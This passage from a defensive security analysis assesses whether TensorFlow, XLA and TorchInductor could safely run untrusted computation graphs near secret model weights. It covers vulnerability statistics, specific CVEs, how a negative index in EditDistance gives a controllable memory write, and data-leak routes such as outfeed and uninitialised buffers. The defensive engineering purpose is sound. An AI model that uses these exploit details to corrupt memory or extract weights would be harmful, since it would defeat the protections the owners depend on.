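Security engineers have built trusted programs on a very different scale. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), which proposes a way to check computations on encrypted data, reports 40,000 to 60,000 lines of trusted code for its own system, depending on the application. It puts seL4, an operating-system kernel with mathematically proven key properties, at tens of thousands of lines. Xen, a program that runs virtual machines, has about 200,000. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have millions of lines because they include Linux. The paper's count for its own system leaves out processor microcode and some firmware, which are not public, so line counts are incomplete even for very small systems.

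None of these systems runs neural networks by itself. The closest comparisons are projects that put TensorFlow inside SGX, Intel's technology for enclaves on ordinary processors. Their enclaves had only about 94 megabytes of fast protected memory, so there was a strong incentive to keep the program small. *secureTF* (2021) compared full TensorFlow with TensorFlow Lite, a reduced version for phones. Using Lite cut the program from 87.4 megabytes to 1.9. It also cut the time to classify an image from 49.8 seconds to 0.7, mainly because the smaller program left more room in the protected memory.

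*TensorSCONE* (Kunkel, Quoc and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same idea, describes its trusted code base as small and reports a 1.2-megabyte program plus a 15-megabyte library. Megabytes don't convert reliably into lines of source code, so these figures show how much a reduced version can shrink the code but not whether the remainder is small enough to audit.

Both projects also ran on CPUs alone. *secureTF* would have had to assume that the GPU and its connection were secure to use one, so its 1.9 megabytes include none of Nvidia's libraries or drivers. A frontier model needs accelerators, so its executor would have to include that software. TensorFlow Lite could not train models, so it would probably not suit experiments that need gradients.

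*secureTF* describes two other designs. Slalom runs the nonlinear steps inside the enclave and sends the matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU. For the small graph, this would mean giving W to the GPU, so the design is unsuitable when W must stay secret. Chiron keeps the work inside the enclave but has to put an interpreter and a model compiler there too. An executor based on XLA or TorchInductor would have to do much the same.

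### A rough estimate of exploitable flaws

Line counts matter because they give a first idea of how many flaws to expect:

```
exploitable flaws = thousands of reachable lines
                    × remaining errors per thousand lines
                    × share an attacker can exploit
```

The best data for the first number is on PyTorch. In Zhang and Ali-Eldin's image-classification test, PyTorch used 7 percent of the CPU functions but 30 percent of the CPU code by size. Applied to OpenNN's 834,000 lines, those shares give 58,000 and 250,000 lines. These estimates are crude because the shares come from an older version and also cover other libraries. The full 834,000 can serve as the high value.

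For the second number, Vander Stoep (2025), of Google's Android team, reports a historical density of about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++. Many of those are now fixed, so the middle case below assumes that PyTorch still has a tenth of that density, and the low case a hundredth. The third number, the share of remaining vulnerabilities that an attacker can use through a graph to reach the weights, is a guess.

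| Case | Reachable lines | Errors per thousand lines | Share exploitable | Expected flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.006 |
| Middle | 250,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 2.5 |
| High | 834,000 | 1 | 50% | 417 |

The high result is about 70,000 times the low one. The number of reachable lines contributes a factor of 14 to that range, the error density a factor of 100, and the exploitable share a factor of 50, so counting lines more carefully would do little to narrow the estimate.

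In the middle case, an average of 2.5 flaws means about an 8 percent chance that there are none, if flaws occur independently, and the attacker needs only one. With the same error density and exploitable share, the company would have to cut the reachable code to 10,000 lines to lower the chance of at least one flaw to about 10 percent. With a tenth of the error density, 100,000 lines would be enough. These figures exclude LLVM, Nvidia's libraries and the driver, so a real executor would be more likely to have an exploitable flaw under the same assumptions.

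The programming language can matter more than the amount of code. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines for Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most such errors. At that density, 250,000 lines would contain 0.05 vulnerabilities on average, including any that nobody can exploit. The Rust estimate is based on a single near miss in about five million lines, so it could easily be several times too low, but that error would be small compared with the gap between the two languages, which is more than a thousandfold.

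The near miss also shows how much the exploitable share depends on the surrounding software. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Android's hardened memory allocator puts inaccessible pages around large blocks, so the overflow would have crashed the program and could not have given an attacker control. In a framework that packs many tensors into one large block, the same error might silently overwrite the next tensor.

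The density of flaws also depends on the code's age, because users and testers have had more time to find flaws in older lines. Zhang and colleagues found that TensorFlow grew by an average of 0.5 million lines a year and PyTorch by 0.4 million, and that most lines stayed unchanged once added. But TensorFlow's developers also made 15,699 changes in the year to April 2025, or about 43 a day, according to Open Hub. A company that freezes its executor at one version avoids new errors but has to pick out the security fixes from later changes and apply them itself.

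Finally, an average density treats every line as equally exposed. Code that multiplies two dimensions from the graph to decide how much memory to reserve handles the attacker's numbers on every run, but a line that chooses a GPU at start-up may never handle anything the attacker wrote. A reviewer with limited time would do better to start with the parser, the shape rules and the kernels' index calculations rather than the largest folders.

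## How malformed shapes and values corrupt memory in TensorFlow

TensorFlow's maintainers published 432 numbered security advisories between 2018 and 2023, so its failures are easier to study than those of the other candidates. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined five deep-learning projects, including PyTorch, and found that only TensorFlow published official advisories. Many of these advisories describe code that uses a number from the graph, such as a dimension or a position, without first checking it.

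### From a wrong number to a wrong address

Kernels turn numbers into memory addresses. They multiply dimensions to calculate how much memory to reserve and use positions to decide which entry to read or write.

The multiplication can go wrong because computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. An unsigned 32-bit number can be at most 4,294,967,295. Anything larger wraps around and starts again from 0:

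```
65,536 × 65,536 = 4,294,967,296   stored in 32 bits as 0
65,537 × 65,536 = 4,295,032,832   stored in 32 bits as 65,536
```

In the first case, a kernel that computes the size this way reserves memory for zero entries. If it then loops over rows and columns separately, it writes more than four billion entries into memory that belongs to something else. With 64-bit arithmetic, the dimensions have to be larger to cause an overflow, but a graph's author can set them to any number.

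CVE-2023-25667 is a real case. According to stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow*, a page that tracks published flaws, TensorFlow computed the size of a video-like input as frames × height × width × channels, and the result overflowed between 2³¹ and 2³². A full-HD recording with 346 frames is long enough:

```
346 × 1,080 × 1,920 × 3 = 2,152,396,800
2³¹                     = 2,147,483,648
```

A signed 32-bit number uses half its range for negative values, so it would store this size as −2,142,570,496. The input is ordinary, since 346 frames last less than 12 seconds at normal speed. Versions 2.12.0 and 2.11.1 contain the fix.

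Fixes are not always available for older versions. The maintainers fixed a similar overflow in `tf.keras.losses.poisson`, a function used in training, for versions 2.9 and later but not for 2.8. The fix depended on Eigen, an external mathematics library whose behaviour had changed between the two versions. A company that freezes its executor at one version would sometimes have to write its own fix.

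A simpler mistake is failing to check an index. Some TensorFlow operations help train models that have a very large number of possible answers by sampling a few answers at a time. These operations receive the correct answers as positions in a list. In CVE-2022-41880, a position beyond the permitted range made the kernel read outside its array on the heap, the memory a program allocates as it runs. The maintainers fixed the bug in version 2.11 and in three older release lines.

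Other kernels take two tensors that are supposed to match. `DynamicStitch` merges several tensors into one, using a second set of tensors, the indices, to place the pieces. In CVE-2023-25659, indices with a different shape from the data caused a read past the end of an array. Versions 2.12.0 and 2.11.1 fixed the bug. TensorFlow's advisory index also lists an earlier missing check in the same operation, for 2022.

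A mismatch can also leak data without a crash. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-37679*, a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a flaw in how TensorFlow handled ragged tensors, whose rows differ in length. A conversion function did not check that all the inner shapes matched. When they didn't, the result had an extra row containing whatever was on the heap. An attacker could read this data from an ordinary output tensor without taking over the program. In an executor, the heap might hold weights or another researcher's results. The maintainers fixed the conversion in version 2.6.0 and several older versions.

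A kernel given an empty tensor or one of the wrong rank (number of dimensions) may try to access an entry or dimension that doesn't exist. For example, the GPU version of an operation that proposes bounding boxes for objects in images needs a `scores` tensor of rank 4 but did not check the rank. The maintainers fixed this flaw, CVE-2022-41888, in version 2.11. *ConFL* (2023), a paper on a fuzzing tool that found 84 flaws in TensorFlow, sorts their causes into shapes, types and values. It concludes that machine-learning frameworks are especially prone to mishandling empty arrays.

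Mismatched integer types are harder to see in the source code. C++ converts silently between signed and unsigned numbers and between 32 and 64 bits:

```
-1 as an unsigned 64-bit number    = 18,446,744,073,709,551,615
5,000,000,000 cut down to 32 bits  = 705,032,704
```

In CVE-2021-37646, a conversion from a signed integer in `StringNGrams`, which cuts text into short runs of words, produced a wrong size, and the memory allocation failed. TensorFlow 2.6.0 contains the fix. A wrong size can do more damage when it goes undetected. In CVE-2023-25671, integer types of different sizes led to an out-of-bounds memory access.

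Sometimes a check catches a malformed input but stops the whole process. TensorFlow's developers use the `CHECK` macro for conditions that they believe can never fail, and the program aborts if one does. `SdcaOptimizer`, a training operation, aborted when either of two inputs did not have rank 2 (CVE-2022-41899, fixed in version 2.11). The usual fix is to test the input earlier and return an error message, so the process can continue with the next graph.

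### An invalid write in EditDistance

*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022), which describes a tool that fuzzes operator kernels directly, traces one memory-corruption flaw to a missing comparison in `EditDistance`. This operation counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. For "cat" and "cart", the answer is 1.

The operation compares two collections of sequences, called the hypothesis and the truth. Each consists of three tensors, which hold the coordinates of the entries, their values, and the shape of the collection. When each entry has three coordinates, the first two identify a sequence and the third gives the position within it. The kernel returns one distance per sequence.

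To find where a distance belongs in the output, the kernel multiplies the first two coordinates by fixed step sizes, called strides, and adds the results. For an output with two rows and two columns, the strides are 2 and 1:

```
sequence (1, 0):    loc = 1×2 + 0×1 = 2      entry 2 of entries 0 to 3
sequence (-3, 0):   loc = -3×2 + 0×1 = -6    no such entry
```

The original kernel checked only that `loc` was smaller than the number of output entries. Since −6 is smaller than 4, the second sequence passed. The kernel then wrote that sequence's distance at location −6. Each output entry is four bytes, so the write landed 24 bytes before the start of the output, in memory that belongs to some other object.

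The attacker controls where the write lands by choosing the coordinates, and influences the written value to some extent by choosing the sequences. Christou and colleagues conclude that an attacker could use the write to take over the process. The flaw received a critical severity rating.

The fuzzer itself used a much cruder input, filling the hypothesis coordinates with a huge negative number (−125,099,896,764 in the Python version of the test). This directed the write hundreds of gigabytes away from the output, where there is usually no memory, so the operating system stopped the program. A tester can infer from such a crash that the write exists. An attacker would replace the huge number with a small one that directs the write to something useful.

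The repair in version 2.9.0 adds one comparison:

```
before:   loc < output_elements
after:    0 <= loc  and  loc < output_elements
```

Checking shapes alone would not have caught the negative coordinates, because the tensor containing them had an acceptable shape. In many graphs, tensor values don't exist until the graph runs.

TensorFlow's index lists three flaws in `EditDistance`: a null-pointer flaw published in 2021, this invalid write in 2022, and an integer overflow in 2023. People had therefore examined and repaired the same kernel twice before the third flaw was reported.

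### Checks that don't stop the code

Some of TensorFlow's flaws are in code that appears to check its inputs. The most common check in its kernels is a macro called `OP_REQUIRES`. If its condition is false, it records an error and leaves the current function. That is enough when the check sits in the kernel's main function. But if the developer has moved the checks into a helper function, only the helper stops:

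```
main function:   call ValidateInputs    a check fails and the helper returns
                 use the inputs         this line runs anyway
```

GCVE's *CVE-2021-29530*, an entry in a public database of flaws, describes this arrangement. It suggests either checking the recorded error after the call or making the helper return its status. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29612* covers the same mistake in an operation that solves systems of equations. The kernel validated its inputs, but the validation had no effect, so a heap overflow was still possible.

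The macro can also cause a flaw when it works as designed. In GCVE's *CVE-2021-29576*, a failed check interrupted the code that was filling in the settings for a three-dimensional pooling operation. This left the settings incomplete and containing invalid data, so a later step could overflow a buffer.

`DCHECK` is another macro that can mislead a reviewer. It works only in debug builds, the slower versions developers use for testing, and compiles to nothing in the version users install. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29608* (2021), the kernel that turns ragged tensors into ordinary ones had several `DCHECK`s against out-of-bounds access, none of which protected a normal installation. A company that builds its own executor could leave these checks on, which would slow execution but turn many memory errors into crashes.

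TensorFlow Lite, the reduced version that fits well into an enclave, has the same weakness. CIRCL's *CVE-2020-15207* (2020) describes how the software converts negative positions, which count from the end as in Python, into ordinary ones. Only a debug check tested the result, so a position that was still negative after conversion could corrupt data. More than 50 titles in the index mention TensorFlow Lite, so its small size of 1.9 megabytes does not make it safe.

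### Flaws that need no kernel

An operator allowlist limits which kernels a graph can call, but TensorFlow processes the graph in several steps before it calls any of them, and each step has had its own memory errors.

TensorFlow first reads the graph. The national vulnerability database run by NIST, the US standards institute, lists an out-of-bounds read and an out-of-bounds write in code that imports and exports graphs in one of TensorFlow's internal formats. TensorFlow then works out data types, and here too a bounds check existed only in debug builds. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* (2023), an attacker who controlled one index could read past the end of a list (CVE-2022-23592). The vulnerability index lists 2.8.0 as the only affected version, so the bug was introduced in new code.

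The shape-inference code that was meant to catch bad shapes could itself read the wrong memory. Arch Linux's security tracker describes CVE-2021-41205 as an out-of-bounds heap read in the shape functions of the `QuantizeAndDequantize` operations, which imitate the rounding that happens when a model runs at lower precision.

Arch Linux lists 34 flaws that TensorFlow 2.6.1 fixed, nine of them in shape inference. In one of the nine, certain values in the requested order of dimensions could overflow a heap buffer in the shape function for `Transpose` (CVE-2021-41216). Language models transpose tensors constantly, so any practical allowlist would include the operation.

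A company cannot avoid these flaws by skipping shape inference. TensorFlow's "eager" mode, the default in version 2, skips it and runs each operation immediately. According to TensorFlow's current security policy, this also skips any checks inside the shape functions. The maintainers consider the effect on security low because an attacker would need to control the model, but in a graph executor the attacker does control it.

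Fuzz tests often call operations one at a time from Python, which normally means eager mode. In graph mode, the shape functions would reject some of the inputs that crashed a kernel in these tests. But these functions can only check shapes that are known in advance, and they would not have caught the negative coordinates in `EditDistance`.

After shape inference, an optimiser called Grappler rewrites the graph to make it faster. One of its techniques, constant folding, precomputes any part of the graph that does not depend on the inputs. In CVE-2021-41204, constant folding could crash the process by trying to copy a "resource tensor", which refers to an object such as a variable rather than holding plain numbers.

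TFSA-2022-167 is more serious. A Grappler function took arguments that set the sizes of its inputs and outputs, and certain combinations made it access memory out of bounds. TensorFlow's index lists the flaw as an out-of-bounds write, while the CVE text on stack.watch describes a read or a crash. That text appears under two CVE numbers with the same fix. Google found the flaw itself and fixed it in version 2.11.0 and three older release lines.

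An executor would therefore have to apply its allowlist before TensorFlow processes the graph, using a separate and much smaller parser. Even then, TensorFlow would run the shape functions of permitted operations, and Grappler would still rewrite the accepted graph.

### The record year by year

Two independent counts of TensorFlow's flaws agree closely.

| Year | CVEs on stack.watch | Advisories in TensorFlow's index | Titles that indicate memory corruption or disclosure |
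|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 6 | – |
| 2019 | 7 | 2 | – |
| 2020 | 35 | 34 | 15 |
| 2021 | 201 | 200 | 59 |
| 2022 | 164 | 170 | 24 |
| 2023 | 22 | 20 | 5 |
| 2024 | 1 | – | – |
| 2025 | 2 | – | – |
| 2026, to April | 0 | – | – |

The 2019 figures probably differ because CVE entries for the 2018 advisories appeared a year late. Lai and colleagues' count of 407 TensorFlow entries in the national database on 10 January 2023 also matches the sum of stack.watch's figures for 2019 to 2022. They describe the growth as exponential, but their figures of 243 for 2021 and 407 for January 2023 are running totals. New entries fell from 201 in 2021 to 164 in 2022.

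The entries after 2023 contain almost nothing about kernels. The one from 2024 is a crash in `upper_bound`, a search operation, when its input does not have rank 2. Debian's *CVE-2023-33976* lists version 2.13 as the fixed version, so this is a 2023 bug that was published late. One of the two from 2025 is about random results from a compiled model, and the other is about a crash in TensorFlow Serving, a separate program for running models on a server. Of the 22 entries for 2023, 21 appeared between 25 and 27 March, and the other, from November, is about unpacking zip files in Java.

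The last column of the table is a rough count, based on titles alone, of out-of-bounds accesses, buffer overflows, uses of freed memory and similar errors. These make up 103 of the 424 advisories from 2020 to 2023, or about a quarter. Most of the others are crashes. A flaw can be more serious than its title suggests. One advisory in TensorFlow's index is titled "Incomplete validation in SparseAdd", while Arch Linux lists the `SparseAdd` flaws as possible code execution.

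Many titles don't reveal whether the flaw allows a read or a write, so a finer split has to come from smaller samples. Christou and colleagues had the most careful one. They sorted 86 TensorFlow crashes by the signal that ended the process. For the 26 that were segmentation faults, in which the operating system stops a program for touching forbidden memory, they found the cause with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses:

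| What happened | Crashes | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A failed check aborted the process | 56 | Crash only |
| Arithmetic error, such as division by zero | 4 | Crash only |
| Access through a null pointer | 18 | Crash only |
| Read from an address the attacker can influence | 6 | May reveal memory |
| Write outside the intended object | 2 | May allow takeover |

A null pointer points to address 0, which the operating system normally blocks, so the program crashes before it reads or writes anything. That leaves eight of the 86 crashes, or 9 percent, that an attacker could use to access memory.

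Arch Linux's labels for the 34 flaws fixed in version 2.6.1 are much more alarming. It lists 13 as possible code execution and six as information disclosure, together 56 percent of the total. One of the 13 is an injection flaw in a command-line tool, unrelated to kernels. The labels seem to describe the worst that might happen, and they don't mean that anyone has built a working attack.

If these shares hold across all 432 advisories, about 40 to 240 of the flaws could expose or corrupt memory. The low figure is the better estimate of how many a competent attacker could use quickly. Even that is a large number for a program that was supposed to be the only barrier around the weights, and it includes only reported flaws.

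### Why the advisories stopped

The number of TensorFlow CVEs fell from 201 in 2021 to none in the first months of 2026. The code may have improved, or the maintainers may have changed what they count as a vulnerability.

The first has some support. Each advisory normally led to a fix, so developers have added several hundred missing checks. Google also looked for flaws itself, and TensorFlow's index marks 39 of the 170 advisories from 2022 as internal discoveries. The share of advisories with titles that indicate memory errors fell from 30 percent in 2021 to 14 percent in 2022, as one would expect if testers had already found the easier ones.

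Fuzzers kept finding new flaws. In December 2022, *SkipFuzz* (2022) reported crashes in 108 TensorFlow functions, from which the developers confirmed 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Six months later, *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) presented Orion, a tool that generates bad inputs using rules drawn from 376 TensorFlow and PyTorch security records. Orion found 135 flaws in the two frameworks, 69 of which the frameworks' developers had confirmed as new. The success of rules based on old flaws suggests that the maintainers had not removed the habits that caused them.

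The same operations also recur in TensorFlow's index. The `QuantizeAndDequantize` family appears in nine titles from 2020 to 2023, with at least one each year. The search operations `UpperBound` and `LowerBound` had an out-of-bounds access in 2021 and a crash in 2022, before the `upper_bound` crash appeared in 2024. The maintainers seem to have fixed the handling of the reported input each time without reviewing the whole kernel.

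The timing doesn't fit gradual improvement either. The maintainers published 21 CVEs within three days in March 2023 and almost none after that, whereas better code would normally produce a long decline in CVEs.

An earlier version of TensorFlow's security policy counted a bug as a vulnerability if it made the program access memory belonging to something else or stop without shutting down properly. For example, the maintainers considered it expected behavior for a file-writing operation to write a file, but a vulnerability for `MatMul` to let somebody run arbitrary code. That rule would suit a graph executor well.

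Under the current policy, only memory corruption that benign models can trigger counts as a vulnerability, and the reporter must demonstrate an exploit against a model that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published. Using a fuzzer to crash a single operation with an odd tensor isn't enough. The maintainers also no longer treat a model's ability to bring down a whole server as a vulnerability.

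The change most likely came between the end of March 2023 and the spring of 2024, though no announcement of it seems to exist. The old rule was probably still in force on 27 March 2023, when a CVE appeared for a failed check in a convolution operation, a flaw that could only cause a crash. On 16 April 2024, the CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) quoted the new sentence that equates untrusted graphs with untrusted code. A copy of TensorFlow's policy from May 2024 contains the condition about benign models.

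The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles reports of software flaws, also described in a notice how Google applied the new approach to models that can carry hidden Python code. Google wanted to treat the problem as sufficiently documented and therefore not a vulnerability. The centre published a CVE anyway to give users a reason to upgrade.

A stricter rule would have had a large effect because a few teams reported so many of the advisories. Researchers at two Chinese companies, Baidu and Qihoo 360, reported 176 of the 200 in 2021. In 2022, members of one laboratory at Brown University, where IvySyn was developed, received credit for 42 of 170. Qihoo 360 reported 15 of the 20 in 2023. Security researchers work partly for recognition, which usually comes as a CVE number. If reports of kernel crashes no longer earned one, a few teams could have lost interest, and most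 of the advisories might never have been filed.

Such a policy can hide many serious bugs. According to *SkipFuzz*, PyTorch's developers do not assign CVEs to crashes of this sort, but when Christou and colleagues analysed 29 PyTorch crashes with AddressSanitizer, 19 were reads or writes that they considered critical for security, compared with eight in TensorFlow.

The change of rule therefore explains the sudden stop much better than hardening does, although hardening probably accounts for part of the earlier decline. This does not prove that TensorFlow's kernels are as bad now as they were in 2021. The maintainers may fix memory errors as ordinary bugs, without an advisory, but then no security feed would announce the fixes and a company would have to spot them among the 43 or so changes a day. A state-level attacker can read the same changes and try each repaired bug on executors that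 have not yet received the fix.

### Absurd arguments

Most of the inputs behind these advisories, such as a pool of size zero, a negative number of elements, or a coordinate of −125 billion, would not occur in a working model. TensorFlow's maintainers can reasonably say that such a flaw matters only if an attacker writes the graph, and that anyone who can write a TensorFlow graph can already read files and open network connections.

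That argument fails for an executor with an operator allowlist. Its users cannot open files or connections, so a memory error would give them something they don't already have. They also choose every shape, value and attribute in the graph. A hostile researcher will send absurd inputs because developers forgot to check for them, and can find examples to try in the index.

The objection is stronger for crashes. If a failed check aborts the process before the kernel touches the wrong memory, the weights stay secret. A company that cares more about secrecy than convenience should probably want more aborts. Crashes are much less dangerous than reads and writes to the wrong memory, but they still interrupt other people's work. An attacker can also make a crash depend on a weight, just as with error messages, so the executor has to count crashes against its output limit.

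An allowlist would also remove many of the flawed kernels. An executor for language models does not need `EditDistance`, `StringNGrams`, image decoding or decision trees. No title in TensorFlow's index names the plain versions of `MatMul`, `Add` or `Softmax`, which suggests that testers and users have already found most of the bugs in the most popular kernels.

The code around them has a worse record. `Add` uses shared broadcasting code, which stretches a small tensor such as b to fit a larger one. That code crashed on dimensions too large for 32 bits (CVE-2022-41890). Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* describes an out-of-bounds read in element-by-element operations when the two inputs had different numbers of entries (CVE-2021-37659). This bug affected only operations that don't use broadcasting, so it probably didn't affect `Add`.

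Other operations that language models need also had flaws. `SplitV`, which divides a tensor into pieces, crashed on negative arguments. `Einsum`, a compact way to write the multiplications in a model's attention layers, used uninitialised memory. Arch Linux lists the `Einsum` flaw and the heap overflow in `Transpose` as possibly allowing code execution, and TensorFlow had both until version 2.6.1. A strict allowlist in front of an earlier version would still have permitted both operations.

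## How XLA and TorchInductor change the risk by generating code

Most of TensorFlow's memory errors were in hand-written operator kernels, where programmers had to write the checks separately for each kernel and could forget some. A graph compiler replaces many of those kernels with code it generates for each graph, so it can put the same check in every kernel it generates. But the attacker's graph then goes through a large optimising compiler, and a mistake there can leave the check out of any of those kernels.

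### From graph to machine code in XLA

XLA usually receives a graph in StableHLO, a set of about 100 operations according to OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview*. It converts the graph to HLO, its internal format. XLA also accepts HLO directly, as text or in binary form, according to OpenXLA's *XLA Terminology*. An executor needs only one input format, so a company could keep StableHLO, which has a detailed specification, and disable the others.

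OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* describes the steps that follow on a GPU. For the small graph, they are roughly these:

1. XLA simplifies the graph and, if the model runs on several chips, divides the work among them.
2. It chooses a layout for each tensor. W's 12 numbers may lie in memory row by row or column by column, and XLA inserts a copy where two operations need different layouts.
3. It decides which operations to hand to Nvidia's libraries and which to compile, and merges operations into larger kernels where it can. The addition and the softmax would probably end up in one kernel.
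4. It fixes the order of the operations, mainly to keep memory use low.
5. It gives each tensor a place in memory, a step called buffer assignment.
6. LLVM or Triton generates the GPU code.
7. The runtime allocates the memory and works through a list of "thunks". Each thunk is one unit of work, such as starting a kernel or calling cuBLAS.

Buffer assignment places tensors inside one big block and lets two of them share a place if the graph never needs both at once. If XLA didn't merge any operations, the small graph's results could look like this, at four bytes per number:

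```
bytes 0 to 31     Z, and later P
bytes 32 to 63    S
```

P can reuse Z's memory because nothing needs Z once S has been computed. If the researcher also requests Z as an output, XLA has to detect this and store P and Z in separate memory. A kernel that writes a few bytes past the end of Z silently changes S.

### What StableHLO's rules remove

Many of the TensorFlow kernels with poor security records have no equivalent in StableHLO. It has no operations for computing edit distance or decoding images. It also has none for processing text, because strings in a StableHLO graph can only be names and settings.

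XLA can also check most shapes before anything runs. A StableHLO graph normally gives every dimension as a fixed number, and OpenXLA's specification lists the conditions each operation must meet. In a matrix multiplication, for example, the two dimensions that the operation sums over must be equal. A researcher who sends an X of shape 2×5 breaks that condition, so XLA should reject the graph before generating a kernel that could read past the end of W.

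Checking shapes in advance doesn't help with indices that the graph computes as it runs, like the negative coordinates in `EditDistance`. The specification therefore defines what happens when an index is out of range:

| Operation | What it does | If an index is out of range |
|---|---|---|
| `slice` | Cuts out a part at a fixed position | The graph is invalid |
| `dynamic_slice` | Cuts out a part at a computed position | The position moves to the nearest one where the whole part fits |
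| `dynamic_update_slice` | Overwrites a part at a computed position | The same |
| `gather` | Collects many parts at computed positions | The same |
| `scatter` | Writes many values to computed positions | That value is skipped |

Moving an index back into range is called clamping. Suppose a graph asks `dynamic_slice` for one row of W, which has rows 0 to 2:

```
row 7 requested:    clamp(0,  7, 3 - 1) = 2    last row
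row -6 requested:   clamp(0, -6, 3 - 1) = 0    first row
```

The researcher gets the wrong row but never sees memory outside W. Likewise, a version of `EditDistance` that placed its results with `scatter` would have dropped the distance meant for location −6. However, an honest researcher whose graph has a bug also gets a plausible wrong answer and no error message.

These rules have exceptions that a graph's author can exploit. `gather` and `scatter` have a flag that declares the indices to be sorted, and `scatter` has another that declares them to be unique. If the indices don't match a declaration, the behaviour is undefined, so the compiler may produce code that does anything. The flags only make the code faster, so an executor could set both to false in every graph it receives.

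StableHLO also allows unknown dimensions, written as a question mark. If a graph adds two tensors of unknown length and the lengths turn out to differ, the behaviour is again undefined. StableHLO has no operation to test for this. According to the specification, "Generating correct code is the responsibility of the producer", and here the producer may be the attacker. An executor should probably refuse graphs with unknown dimensions. Researchers would then have to pad their inputs to a standard length or compile a separate graph for each length.

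The StableHLO specification leaves each implementation to handle any run-time error it doesn't explicitly cover, including integer overflow and out-of-bounds access. According to the specification, real StableHLO programs also sometimes contain attributes it doesn't describe. One of these makes an operation's output share memory with its input. The executor's allowlist therefore has to cover attributes as well as operations.

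### Feeding hostile graphs to XLA

At least seven advisories in TensorFlow's index name XLA:

| Advisory | Flaw |
|---|---|
| TFSA-2022-059 | Null pointer in the code that builds XLA's compilation cache |
| TFSA-2023-005 | Null pointer in `ParallelConcat` |
| TFSA-2023-007 | Segmentation fault in `Bincount` |
| TFSA-2023-009 | Null pointer in `RandomShuffle` |
| TFSA-2023-011 and TFSA-2023-013 | Arithmetic error in `TensorListSplit` |
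| TFSA-2023-019 | Arithmetic error in `AvgPoolGrad` |

OSV's *CVE-2023-25676* (2023), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes TFSA-2023-005, in which `ParallelConcat` crashed when its shape parameter had a rank of zero. The entry's severity score reflects only a loss of availability, with no effect on secrecy. The other flaws are probably similar, although a segmentation fault like the one in `Bincount` can also come from a stray memory read or write.

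There is little sign that many people have attacked the compiler, so a record of only seven crashes is weak evidence that it is secure. A single researcher at Qihoo 360, known as r3pwnx, reported all six of the 2023 flaws, and Google found the other one. TensorFlow's advisories stopped soon afterwards, and OpenXLA does not seem to publish any.

Most of these flaws also seem to be in code that runs before XLA itself. `ParallelConcat` and `TensorListSplit` are TensorFlow operations that StableHLO doesn't have, so TensorFlow has to translate them before XLA can compile them. An executor that accepts only StableHLO could leave this translation code out.

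Bugs in TensorFlow's own graph-rewriting code suggest what a more thorough search of XLA might find. The index lists an out-of-bounds heap write in Grappler (TFSA-2022-032), besides the one Google fixed in version 2.11. Six titles from 2022 mention MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers that StableHLO also uses. Five describe crashes, and TFSA-2022-057 includes out-of-bounds heap accesses. Google found all six itself. XLA's passes do a similar job and are also written in C++, so it would be surprising if they had no such errors.

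According to TensorFlow's policy, compiling with XLA through the recommended entry points "should be safe". The exceptions are some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools, which are not designed for untrusted data, so an executor should be built without them.

The statement has some practical value because TensorFlow's maintainers recognise a flaw as a vulnerability only if it occurs in a scenario they describe as safe. Memory corruption that a hostile graph causes during compilation might therefore qualify, whereas corruption in an ordinary kernel does not. However, the policy links to the entry points in the XLA and JAX documentation, and the JAX one starts from a Python function that the user wrote. It is unclear whether the statement also covers a StableHLO file from a stranger, and a company should ask Google before assuming that it does.

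### Custom calls and other exits

XLA's guarantees do not cover the native function that a custom call runs. That function receives raw memory addresses, and its author decides which shapes to check. Even on a GPU system, the function runs on the host CPU, inside the executor's process.

OpenXLA's documentation on custom calls has an example that adds two lists, repeating the shorter one as often as necessary. The longer list has 2,048 numbers and so does the output. The function loops over the longer list and writes one number to the output each time. XLA can't work out the output's shape for a function it knows nothing about, so it takes the shape from the graph. A hostile graph could give a smaller one:

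```
numbers the function writes:    2,048
room in the declared output:       16
written past the end:           2,032 numbers = 8,128 bytes
```

The attacker also chooses the written values, since they are sums of two inputs. The example compares the two lengths, but with C++'s `assert`, which developers commonly disable in release builds. TensorFlow's `DCHECK` has the same problem. The documentation describes functions that check dimensions properly and return an error, but whoever writes each custom call has to use them.

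XLA's built-in custom calls on GPUs include `CreateBuffer`, which creates a block of memory without clearing it, and `Unpin`, which frees a block and returns its contents. As the specification describes them, a graph that calls `CreateBuffer` and then `Unpin` would get back whatever the previous user of that memory left there, without exploiting a bug. On a shared executor, that could be another researcher's results or a temporary copy of some weights.

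A complete ban on custom calls would be awkward because a frontier model needs many devices. OpenXLA's overview of the GPU compiler shows that when JAX divides a graph among several devices, the instructions for dividing each tensor appear in the graph as custom calls. The company could exempt the name used for these calls from the ban, or add the instructions itself after checking the researcher's graph.

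StableHLO also has ordinary operations that move data out of the graph. `send` can transfer a tensor to the host, and every running program can write a stream of data to an "outfeed", whose destination depends on the implementation. Code compiled with JAX can also call a Python function on the host. An executor has to refuse all of these operations or count the data they send against its output limit, because otherwise a graph could return P as its only official output and send W through the outfeed.

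### TorchInductor's detour through source code

Like XLA, TorchInductor begins by simplifying the graph and merging operations, but at this stage a malformed graph in TorchInductor is more likely to cause a Python exception than a memory error.

TorchInductor then writes the Triton or C++ source code, normally along with a Python program that allocates memory and calls the kernels in order. On a CPU, a C++ compiler such as GCC compiles the source code into a shared library, which PyTorch loads into its own process. Operations that TorchInductor can't compile go to PyTorch's handwritten kernels, so those kernels remain in the trusted code base unless an allowlist excludes them.

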